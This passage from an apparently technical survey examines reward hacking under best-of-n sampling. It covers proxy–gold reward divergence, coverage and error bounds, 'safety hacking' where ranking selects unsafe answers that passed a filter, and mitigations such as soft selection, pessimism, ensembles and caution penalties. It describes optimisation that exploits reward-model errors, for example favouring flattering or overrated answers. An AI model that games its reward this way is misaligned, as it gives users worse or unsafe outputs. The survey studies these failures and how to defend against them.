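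This difference led Gao and colleagues to reject KL divergence as a way to compare how strongly two methods optimise. A model can move far from the reference model without changing the reward. Suppose a reference model begins one answer in a hundred with "Certainly", and training makes it begin every answer that way. That adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence and barely affects quality, while best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, may change quality greatly. A small, targeted change can also have a large effect on behaviour. Within a single method, KL divergence still gave regular and predictable curves.

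The two methods look more alike when plotted against proxy reward, the quantity that both directly increase. At first, reinforcement learning needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. Which method scores higher on gold reward therefore depends on how far the optimisation goes. The result comes from one training setup with mostly default settings, which may not have been the best for reinforcement learning.

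Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty's effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

The decline is attributed mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. A related error arises if informative answers merely happen to be long, because selecting for length then favours padding.

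One riddle from the experiments shows how irregular the results for a single prompt can be: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the selected answers included these:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A description of a borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
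| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score falls and then recovers, while the smooth curves show averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole above the riddle's usual answer, a sponge. The experiments therefore measure how much two reward models of related design disagree, but not how much the gold model's preferences differ from what people want.

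### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues study the shapes the curve can take in theory. They describe each answer by its percentile u under the proxy reward and write t(u) for the true reward at that percentile. The average true reward under best-of-n is then the average of t(u) weighted by n·uⁿ⁻¹.

Their theorem covers best-of-n and other methods that shift weight steadily towards higher percentiles as the search gets heavier. It states that for any bounded true reward, the average either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. If t(u) has a nonzero slope at both ends, the slopes determine which of four curves results:

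| Slope of t at the lowest percentiles | Slope of t at the highest percentiles | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Rises throughout |
| Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
| Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Down | Down | Falls throughout |

The last curve comes from a second reward model in Wahi's example. This model wrongly gives its highest score, 0.90, to answer a, which is worthless and makes up half of the reference model's output. The average true reward drops from 0.31 with one candidate to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four.

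However, the theorem is false for some bounded true rewards. Take t(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰. It rises to 0.70 at the 77th percentile, falls to 0.28 at the 97th and rises to 1 at the top. Under best-of-n the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so the average true reward is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100)

The value is 0.42 for one candidate, 0.55 for four and 0.45 for 27, and then rises towards 1, so the curve has two turning points. The proof uses a classical result about how many times an average can change sign, but that result applies to averages of a fixed function, and the function in the proof changes with n.

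The conclusion does hold if t(u) changes direction at most once, because averaging it with the weights n·uⁿ⁻¹ cannot add turns. A reward model that is informative over most of its range and misleading only near the top meets this condition, so it is reasonable to expect a single peak for many prompts. But a developer who sees true reward begin to fall cannot be sure that it will keep falling. The theorem also treats n as continuous and allows values below 1. If the peak lies below n = 1, an actual search will show only the decline.

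Khalaf and colleagues also tested trained reward models as proxies for a larger reward model, which they treated as the true reward. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 25% label noise in some of the training sets. Where reward hacking appeared, the average true reward rose to a peak and then fell.

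### Coverage and the size of the errors

Huang and colleagues connect the decline to two measurable quantities. The first is the reward model's mean squared error, ε², averaged over answers from the reference model. The second is coverage, which they measure by comparing the reference model p with a target distribution q that gives good answers:

C = Σ q(y)² / p(y)

A larger C means worse coverage. If 5% of the reference model's answers are correct, and the target returns only those answers, in the same relative proportions, then C is 1/0.05 = 20.

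These quantities matter because optimisation changes how much each error contributes to the average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under any distribution is at most √(C·ε²), with C calculated for that distribution. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so its C is at most n and its average error is at most ε√n. In Wahi's first example, ε is 0.126, so the average error is at most 0.36 with eight candidates and 1.0 with 64. The reward model overrates the selected answers by an average of 0.10 with eight candidates and 0.58 with 64.

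Best-of-n can come close to the limit when errors are rare and large. Suppose a reward model overrates one-sixteenth of the answers by 0.4, which puts them at the top of the ranking, and scores all the others exactly. Its root-mean-square error is 0.1, and it overrates a single random answer by 0.025 on average. With sixteen candidates, however, there is a 64% chance that at least one is overrated and gets selected, so the model overrates the selected answer by 0.26 on average.

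More candidates also make it more likely that the pool contains a good answer. For true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as n grows, while the second grows. They balance at n = (C/ε)^(2/3), where the shortfall is of order (C·ε²)^(1/3). With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, this suggests about 160 candidates. The calculation omits constants, so it shows how the best n depends on C and ε, but 160 is not a recommended setting.

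Huang and colleagues also prove that any method that samples answers and looks up their scores and probabilities will, in at least one case, fall short of the target by at least ¼√(C·ε²). Best-of-n can do worse than this general limit even with the best n. Reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 reduces the general limit by the same factor, but reduces the guaranteed shortfall of best-of-n by a factor of only 100. They also propose a more elaborate selection rule, which matches the general limit up to a constant factor.

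When rewards are simply right or wrong, the target raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the general limit. These are worst-case results, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may overstate how much a reward model's errors matter.

In their experiments on GSM8K, the effect of more search on accuracy depended heavily on the reward model. With OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy for several reference models rose and then fell as the number of candidates, n, increased, while the proxy reward kept rising. The following table gives the change in accuracy at 8,192 candidates, relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini.

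| Reward model | Parameters | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% |

The standard errors are about one percentage point. With three of the four reward models, accuracy did not fall below its starting point even with thousands of candidates. Where accuracy was higher at n = 8,192 than at the start, it may still have peaked at a smaller n. A larger reward model does not always produce a larger gain. On MATH, a set of harder problems, LLAMA-RM raised accuracy by 42% and the larger ARMO-RM by 22%.

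### Best-of-n looks better by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether average true reward is the right quantity to study, since pairwise comparisons do not determine its scale. They instead measure success by the win rate against the reference model, again counting a tie as half a win. They define the reward model's error, ε_pw, as how often it misranks two random answers from the reference model. Unlike mean squared error, ε_pw does not change when the scores are rescaled.

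Their analysis of best-of-n compares it with a target distribution through a cut-off M. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n falls short of the target's win rate by at most

(M + n)·ε_pw + E(M) + e^(−n/M)

for any choice of M. The first term covers ranking errors. E(M) is the amount of the target's probability that lies above M times the reference probability, added up over all answers. The last term covers the chance that n draws are too few. For the target that returns only the correct 5% of answers, E(M) is zero when M is 20. With an ε_pw of 0.001, the sum is 0.41 for 20 candidates, 0.12 for 78 and 0.52 for 500. Search can still go too far, because the first term grows with n.

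Sriraman and Block then prove that, with the right n, best-of-n guarantees a shortfall within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any sampling method can guarantee. This does not contradict the result of Huang and colleagues, because the two papers measure success and error differently.

Average reward and win rate differ most when rare answers have extreme rewards. Suppose the reference model almost always gives answers worth 1, with a negligible chance of giving one worth 100. A target that gives the better answer 1% of the time has an average reward of 1.99, almost double the reference model's, but wins only 50.5% of the time against it. The worst cases for best-of-n under average reward rely on such answers, and missing them lowers the win rate only slightly.

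Win rate can also understate the harm from heavy search. In Wahi's first example, the true win rate against the reference model peaks near 77% with eight candidates and falls to 50% with 1,024, which suggests only that the benefit of searching has disappeared. But the average true reward has fallen to a third of its starting value. Win rate is suitable when only the ranking of answers matters. Average reward is more informative when some bad answers are much worse than others, provided the difference can be measured. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, because the win rate equals ½ plus half the improvement in accuracy.

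### When a safety filter comes first

Many systems use a safety model to filter out unacceptable candidates before a reward model ranks the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that the ranking step can magnify the filter's mistakes. They call it safety hacking when the search returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

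The outcome depends on the highest rewards among the safe and unsafe answers that pass. Choose any score as a threshold, and let A and B be the probabilities that one reference answer is safe or unsafe, respectively, while passing the filter and scoring above the threshold. The search certainly returns an unsafe answer if the pool contains at least one of the second kind and none of the first. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

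(1 − A)ⁿ − (1 − A − B)ⁿ

If 1% of the reference model's answers are unsafe but pass the safety filter and outscore every safe answer, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is at least 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. More generally, this probability approaches one as the number of candidates grows if, above some score threshold, the expected number of safe answers tends to zero while the expected number of unsafe answers grows without limit. The threshold may rise with the number of candidates. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the safety and reward models have arbitrarily small average errors.

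In one simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. Safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. With 8,192 candidates, about 3,200 safe and 80 unsafe answers pass on average, and the highest score is about 1.5 among the safe answers and 2.6 among the unsafe ones. The share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

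The effect was much smaller with real models and depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and filtered them with Llama Guard 3. They then used the classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, to identify unsafe answers among those that passed. With the Beaver reward model, the share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With a Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%, even though the candidates and the filter's decisions were the same.

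They then separated the two ways the search could select an unsafe answer. With 256 candidates, it had only unsafe answers to choose from in 1.6% of cases, whichever reward model it used. It chose an unsafe answer over an available safe one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The difference between the reward models therefore came entirely from how they ranked the answers. A larger pool can make the results safer if the reward model favours safe answers, but the trend up to 256 candidates does not guarantee safety with more candidates. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so these percentages measure disagreement between two safety models and only approximate the rate of harmful answers.

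### Consistently bad answers

Wahi's first example also shows why low variance is weak evidence of quality. In the table below, the shortfall is how far the selected answer's true reward falls below 0.90, the true reward of the best answer.

| n | Average true reward | Variance of proxy reward | Variance of true reward | Mean squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.46 |
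| 8 | 0.68 | 0.027 | 0.066 | 0.11 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.00004 | 0.0005 | 0.64 |

With 1,024 candidates, almost every run returns answer e, so both rewards have almost no variance. A developer who chose n for the most consistent scores would pick the setting with the worst answers. Variance makes up 58% of the mean squared shortfall at n = 8, but nearly all of it is bias at n = 1,024.

Heavy search can produce consistently poor answers even when their texts differ. If a reward model gives near-maximum scores to any answer that flatters the user, search may return a different flattering answer each time, with little variance in the proxy reward. Repeated runs would not reveal the problem, because every run uses the same faulty reward model. Detecting it requires a separate measure of quality that does not share the fault. This measure must be applied to the answers that the search selects, because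 a random sample from the reference model will seldom contain the rare answers that heavy search favours.

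## Ways to soften or stop the search

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, which determines both how many candidates the program generates and how strongly it optimizes for the reward model's scores. Increasing n therefore also exposes the output to more of the reward model's errors. Some methods control the amount of search and the strength of optimization separately. Others keep best-of-n unchanged and use measurements of true reward to choose n.

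### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates as usual but picks the winner by a weighted lottery. Candidate i wins with probability

e^(λrᵢ) / (e^(λr₁) + … + e^(λrₙ))

where λ is 1/β, as before. Suppose the pool contains three candidates with rewards of 1, 2 and 3.

| Selection | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 0.67 |
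| λ = 0.69 | 14% | 29% | 57% | 2.43 | 0.53 |
| λ = 2 | 2% | 12% | 87% | 2.85 | 0.16 |
| Best-of-3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 0 |

When λ = 0, the scores have no effect and the method reproduces the reference model. As λ grows, the random draw approaches best-of-n. The method uses the same amount of compute as best-of-n and needs no extra information, but it depends on the units of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ.

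If λ stays fixed while n grows, the answers approach the tilted distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the two, taken from the tilted distribution to soft best-of-n, is at most

sinh²(λ/2) / n

and that no faster rate than 1/n is possible in general. The constant grows quickly with λ. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats, the formula asks for 14 candidates when λ is 2, 366 when λ is 5 and about 55,000 when λ is 10. With a large λ and a modest pool, soft best-of-n is therefore little different from ordinary best-of-n.

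A fixed λ also limits the harm from further search. In Wahi's first example, where two rare answers have inflated scores, soft best-of-n with λ = 6 approaches an average true reward of 0.67 as the pool grows, while ordinary best-of-n eventually does worse than a single answer. The variance of the proxy reward settles at 0.03 instead of shrinking to almost nothing. But a much larger λ would again favour the overrated answers, so the choice of λ still matters.

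Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, keeps the rule of returning the top candidate and makes the number of candidates random. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. Averaging the best-of-n weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the random n gives each answer at reward quantile u a weight of

(μu + 1) e^(μ(u−1))

The exponential in u makes this nearly a tilted distribution with the quantile as its reward. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, when the two distributions have the same average reward, their KL divergences from the reference model differ by at most 0.007 nats. This result assumes uniformly distributed rewards, so it does not carry over to raw scores that are distributed differently. There is also little room to improve on best-of-n, whose win rate is already within one percentage point of the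 best possible.

Best-of-Poisson gives finer control than ordinary best-of-n because μ can take any positive value, whereas going from one candidate to two moves best-of-n by up to 0.19 nats. With μ = 3, the program draws four candidates on average, and the selected quantile has a mean of 0.77 and a variance of 0.041, compared with 0.80 and 0.027 for best-of-4. The spread is wider partly because the program draws only one candidate in 5% of runs. Best-of-Poisson does not prevent reward hacking by itself. In the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as μ increased, as it did with n.

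### Revising one answer repeatedly

Soft best-of-n can only choose among independent draws, which wastes effort when good answers are rare. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, propose QAlign, which starts from one complete answer and revises it many times. Each step works as follows:

1. The program picks a random position in the current answer and keeps the text before it.
2. The reference model writes a new ending.
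3. The program accepts the new answer with probability min{1, e^((r_new − r_old)/β) × (old length / new length)}. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

With β = 0.5, a new answer of equal length that scores half a point lower has a 37% chance of acceptance. The length ratio corrects for the random choice of cutting point, since each point is less likely to be chosen in a longer text. The language model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the same model writes the new endings. QAlign therefore needs only a reward model and a language model that can continue a given opening.

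This procedure is a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is the tilted distribution for the chosen β, so more steps bring it closer to a fixed target. Best-of-n has no fixed target, because increasing n acts like lowering β and so relies more heavily on the reward model. Faria and Smith derive an approximation in which, for normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 resembles a tilted distribution with β of about 0.62 and best-of-1,000 resembles one with β of about 0.32.

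The method takes time because its steps must run one after another. Successive answers also share their openings, so a chain may explore slowly. Faria and Smith tuned β on 128 training problems until the program accepted about half of the proposals.

For questions with a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote over the chain rather than returning the last answer. For open-ended tasks, it returns the text that overlaps most with the other texts in the chain. Either method makes the final output less variable than a single draw from the tilted distribution.

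Faria and Smith tested QAlign with the language model TÜLU3-8B-SFT and its companion reward model, TÜLU3-8B-RM, using 1,024 samples per question. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the average covers five benchmarks.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 74.3 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Vote weighted by e^(r/β) | 85.2 | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Plain majority vote | 86.3 | 49.4 | 62.3 |
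| QAlign | 87.8 | 58.0 | 67.1 |

QAlign beats best-of-n by 13.6 points, but a plain vote, which ignores the reward model, accounts for 8.8 of them. The remaining 4.8 points are better evidence that the Markov chain helps. The comparison also overstates QAlign's advantage, because it uses 1,024 candidates, well past the point where best-of-n peaked.

In a second experiment, Faria and Smith trained a reward model specifically for mathematics and applied it to solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 4,096 per problem. On GSM8K, best-of-n was temporarily ahead of QAlign, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign kept improving.

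### Choosing when to stop

A developer who can measure true reward on some answers can look for the peak directly. HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores and converts the proxy scores to quantiles. For best-of-n it then solves

∫ t(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where t(u) is the true reward at quantile u. The left side is the rate at which average true reward changes with n, so the solution marks a turning point. For soft best-of-n, the corresponding condition is that true reward and proxy quantile have zero covariance among the selected answers. At that λ, leaning further towards higher-ranked answers no longer brings any gain.

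The calibration takes little compute but needs a true score for every answer in the set. In their main demonstration, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, written by one Pythia-1.4B model and scored by another. They defined the true reward to equal the proxy except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. With around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, even when the two rewards differed only on the top 5% of answers.

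HedgeTune relies on the theorem that true reward has at most one turning point. In the earlier counterexample to that theorem, the equation has two solutions: a local peak near n = 4 and the worst setting in that region near n = 26. A developer can avoid choosing the second by using the same labels to calculate the average true reward over a range of n.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, reduce the labelling to one answer per prompt. Their method also uses a pool of unlabelled answers to each prompt and a model that predicts true reward. For each prompt and each n, they calculate

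average predicted reward of the best-of-n winners + w × (observed reward − predicted reward)

and then average over prompts. The first term comes from the unlabelled pool. The second uses the labelled answer to correct the predictions, with a weight w equal to the factor by which best-of-n changes that answer's probability, roughly n·uⁿ⁻¹. The program can estimate u by counting how many answers in the pool score lower, so it does not need the language model's probabilities.

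For n = 16, a labelled answer at the 95th percentile has a weight of 7.4, and a median answer has a weight of 0.0005. If the first answer is right and the predictor gave it a 60% chance of being right, the correction for that prompt is 7.4 × (1 − 0.6), or about 3. That value is not informative for a single prompt, but the errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust.

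The method offers two ways to choose n. One selects the n with the highest estimated true reward. The other, Safe Improvement, calculates a lower confidence bound for each n on the gain over a single answer, then selects the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is positive. With enough labels, Safe Improvement has a high, preset probability of choosing an n that is at least as good on average as not searching, though results on individual prompts can still be worse.

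Schweisthal and colleagues tested values of n from 1 to 256 on GSM8K, using three language models (Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B) and two reward models, from the OASST and Skywork families. They chose n using 3,973 prompts with one label each, and fitted the predictor on another 3,500 prompts. Without the predictor, the weighted estimator's confidence intervals at n = 256 were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide. With Qwen and the OASST reward model, where heavy search often did harm, Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate, and both did much better than always using 256 candidates.

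Precision falls as n grows because few labelled answers resemble the ones that heavy search selects. Of 3,973 random answers, only about 16 will be in the top 1/256 for their prompts, and on average those 16 carry 63% of the total weight. HedgeTune and the doubly robust method affect the spread of answers only through the n they recommend, and a smaller n usually leaves more variety.

### Capping how much an answer can gain

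The average error of the selected scores is at most √(C·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error and C measures how far the selected distribution strays from the reference model. Huang and colleagues therefore penalise C itself. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to maximise average proxy reward minus β times the χ²-divergence, which is (C − 1)/2. The solution is

q(y) = p(y) × max{0, (r(y) − τ)/β}

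with the cut-off τ set so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer's multiplier rises in a straight line with its reward, where tilting would raise it exponentially, and answers below τ never appear.

In the five-answer example from the discussion of best-of-n, with rewards from 1 to 5, setting β to 1 gives a cut-off of 1.83. The probability of the worst answer, A, falls to zero, and B, C, D and E have probabilities of 5%, 47%, 33% and 16%. The average reward is 3.59, compared with 2.75 for the reference model, and the variance is 0.66, compared with 0.99. E becomes 3.17 times as likely as before, and more sampling does not raise that factor.

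To sample from this distribution, the program draws N answers and sorts them by score to estimate τ. It then goes through the answers one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts. In the example, it always accepts E, accepts D 68% of the time, C 37% and B 5%, and needs 3.17 draws on average. In general, the number of draws grows with the reward range divided by β. Sampling from the tilted distribution the same way can require exponentially many draws in that ratio. If the ratio is 10, this distribution needs roughly 10 draws, while the tilted one can need roughly 22,000.

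Huang and colleagues prove that when β is about ε/√C, the algorithm's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best any sampling method can achieve. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes about 450 candidates when C = 20 and ε = 0.01, while best-of-n needs about 160 for its weaker guarantee. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N becomes. But developers rarely know C or ε, so they have to tune β on examples with known answers.

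They compared the algorithm with best-of-n using Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 candidates. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9 | −5.6 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | +5.6 | +4.1 | +18.4 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.0 | +12.1 | +41.5 | +41.7 |
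| ARMO-RM | +12.4 | +13.1 | +26.7 | +21.7 |

The standard errors are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so the only clear difference is with OASST on GSM8K, where the algorithm prevented a loss in accuracy but did almost no better than a single answer. The comparison also used the best β for the new algorithm but a fixed, very large n for best-of-n, which would have been a stronger baseline with a tuned n. Huang and colleagues note that their theory predicts only a small advantage on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong.

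Sriraman and Block offer a simpler cap. Their method draws N candidates and returns one at random from the N/M highest-scoring. With N = 1,024 and M = 16, for example, it picks from the top 64. As N grows, the result approaches the reference model restricted to its top 1/M of answers, so no answer becomes more than about M times as likely as it was under that model. The method takes the same compute as best-of-n and uses only the ranking of the scores.

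In the bound on the win-rate shortfall, the term for ranking errors grows with n for best-of-n. Here the term is M·ε_pw, where ε_pw is the rate at which the reward model misranks pairs, and it stays fixed as N increases. In Wahi's first example, M = 5 with a large pool gives an average true reward of 0.79, higher than best-of-n reaches at any n. The choice of M matters as much as the choice of n did, though. With M = 256, the program returns only the worst of the overrated answers, and the average true reward is 0.10.

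Once N is large, the selected quantile is uniform over the top 1/M, and its variance stops falling at 1/(12M²), or 0.0013 for M = 8. This is lower than the 0.0031 for best-of-16, which has a similar proxy win rate of 94%. But the program can return any answer in the top group, so the texts remain as varied as that group.

Sriraman and Block support their method with proofs, including one showing that InferenceTimePessimism can have an arbitrarily larger shortfall in win rate than their method, even with the best β. They still expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when a developer can tune n.

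### Discounting doubtful scores

A cap treats all high-scoring answers alike. Another approach lowers the scores of only those answers the reward model may have scored wrongly, then runs best-of-n on the adjusted scores.

Developers can use an ensemble of reward models to detect disagreement about an answer. They train several models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the minimum. Suppose three models give a conventional answer 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 and an unusual one 0.30, 0.70 and 1.40. The unusual answer has the higher average (0.80 against 0.75), but the conventional one has the higher minimum (0.70 against 0.30).

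Averaging works well only if the models make different mistakes. When a single model whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 picks from sixteen equally good answers, it overrates the winner by 1.77. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces this to 0.79. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces it only to 1.37, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it to 1.25. If all the models learned to overrate long answers from the same data, even taking the lowest of their scores would not reveal the problem. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble of five also takes five times as much compute to score the answers, though it doesn't require generating more text.

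The "caution" penalty of Yu and colleagues needs only one reward model. They train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the language model. On familiar kinds of text the predictor does this well, and on unfamiliar text it tends to fail. The adjusted score is

r(y) − w × (prediction error)²

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Training requires prompts and sampled answers but no true-reward labels, though choosing w well does. At the time of use, the penalty costs about as much as another reward-model call per candidate.

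Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K and tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST reward model and 1 to 512 candidates. Each cell gives the peak accuracy and then the accuracy at 512 candidates, both in per cent.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
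| Caution alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates by 9.6 points. It also raised peak accuracy, which none of the caps on OASST's influence had clearly done. On the two harder tests, the program did best when it chose the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model. That result is as much evidence that this reward model is weak on hard problems as it is that the penalty is strong.

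The choice of features mattered. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Increasing the predictor's size roughly halved the prediction error but slightly lowered accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger predictors had become good at reproducing unfamiliar answers too.

Some of the penalty's benefit may come from catching formatting errors. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also didn't give the final number in the required format, which a familiarity score can easily detect.

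Ensembles and caution still select the candidate with the highest adjusted score, so the spread of adjusted scores behaves as it does under best-of-n. Caution probably also reduces variety in the texts, because with many candidates it favours those closest to the model's usual output.

### Good answers that look unusual

The main objection to pessimism is that an unusual answer may be unusual because it is better. Yu and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism overly conservative because it restrains every departure from the reference model, whether or not the reward model is wrong about it. In the five-answer example, if the reward model is exactly right, E is the best answer. Best-of-64 returns it 96% of the time, while InferenceTimePessimism with β = 1 returns it 16% of the time, however many candidates it draws. Sriraman and Block concede that their own variant may also be too conservative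 in practice. Block is an author of all three papers, so the criticism is partly a revision of earlier work.

One reply is that a developer with a good reward model can reduce the pessimism. Lowering β to 0.1 raises E's share to 62.5%, and in the Phi-3-Mini experiments the tuned algorithm lost almost nothing with the reliable LLAMA-RM.

The lower bound of Huang and colleagues implies a more basic limit. Two situations can have the same samples, probabilities and proxy scores, even though a rare top-scoring answer is brilliant in one and overrated in the other. A method that uses only those quantities must treat both situations alike, so it will either miss some brilliant answers or accept some bad ones. The bound describes the worst case, and real reward models may make errors with a pattern that a program can learn. Caution is designed to use such a pattern, and its results on GSM8K suggest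 that one exists there.

School mathematics is a favourable test for a familiarity penalty because correct solutions mostly look alike. On a task where the user wants an original proof or an unexpected story, the same penalty could remove the best candidates. Checking for this requires true-reward labels for high-scoring answers that the penalty rejects, and a random sample will rarely include such answers.

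## How the quality of searched answers compares with fine-tuned models

A developer with a reference model and some preference data can use the data to choose among the model's answers or to change its weights. Which approach gives better answers depends on the method and on how far each is taken. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning at low levels of proxy reward, but that reinforcement learning later reached a higher peak. Recent tests against fine-tuned models have also had mixed results.

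### Tests against preference-trained models

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) reports a summarisation test in which search produced answers roughly as good as those of a model fine-tuned with DPO. The search used a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first. Unlike a single score per answer, such a model can represent circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The search method, Best-of-Nash, draws N answers, compares every pair, and finds a lottery over the candidates that wins at least half the time against any one of them, by the model's estimates. If one candidate beats all the others, the lottery always returns it.

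LLaMA3-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters, generated 64 answers for each of 100 prompts per dataset. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each selected answer with a reference answer from the dataset. It judged every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a draw. The table gives wins plus half the draws, in per cent.

| Dataset | Single answer | Highest average preference | Best-of-Nash |
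|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit summaries) | 62.9 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9 | 45.7 | 48.8 |

On TL;DR, Best-of-Nash reached about the same win rate as LLaMA3-DPO, a DPO-trained version of the same model. But LLaMA3-DPO was trained on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback rather than on preferences between summaries, which might have given a stronger baseline. With only 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a gap of a few points.

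The lottery itself contributed little. The middle column shows a simpler rule that returns the candidate with the highest average chance of beating the others. In 74% of the sets of 64 candidates that Hosseini and colleagues checked, this candidate beat every other one, so both rules returned the same answer. In a separate test on HelpSteer2 with 128 candidates, ordinary best-of-n raised the win rate from 47% to 64%, and Best-of-Nash raised it to 68%. Hosseini and colleagues did not compare ordinary best-of-n with the DPO model.

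Search did much better than fine-tuning in a test with Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model. Its win rate on HelpSteer2 was 34.2% for a single answer, 41.5% after fine-tuning with Nash-MD, and 50.5% with Best-of-Nash search. All three used the same starting model, and both methods used the same preference model. The fine-tuning lasted only one epoch and mostly turned losses into draws, with outright wins rising only from 13% to 14%. The fine-tuned model was a weak baseline, and Hosseini and colleagues limit their conclusion to that model size and training budget.

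Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compared search with stronger fine-tuning on a task where answers had to be both helpful and harmless. Their method, LARA, ranks candidates by

r − λc

where r is a helpfulness score, c is a harm score and λ is the price of harm. They set λ by sampling from the reference model and finding the lowest price that keeps average harm within a chosen budget.

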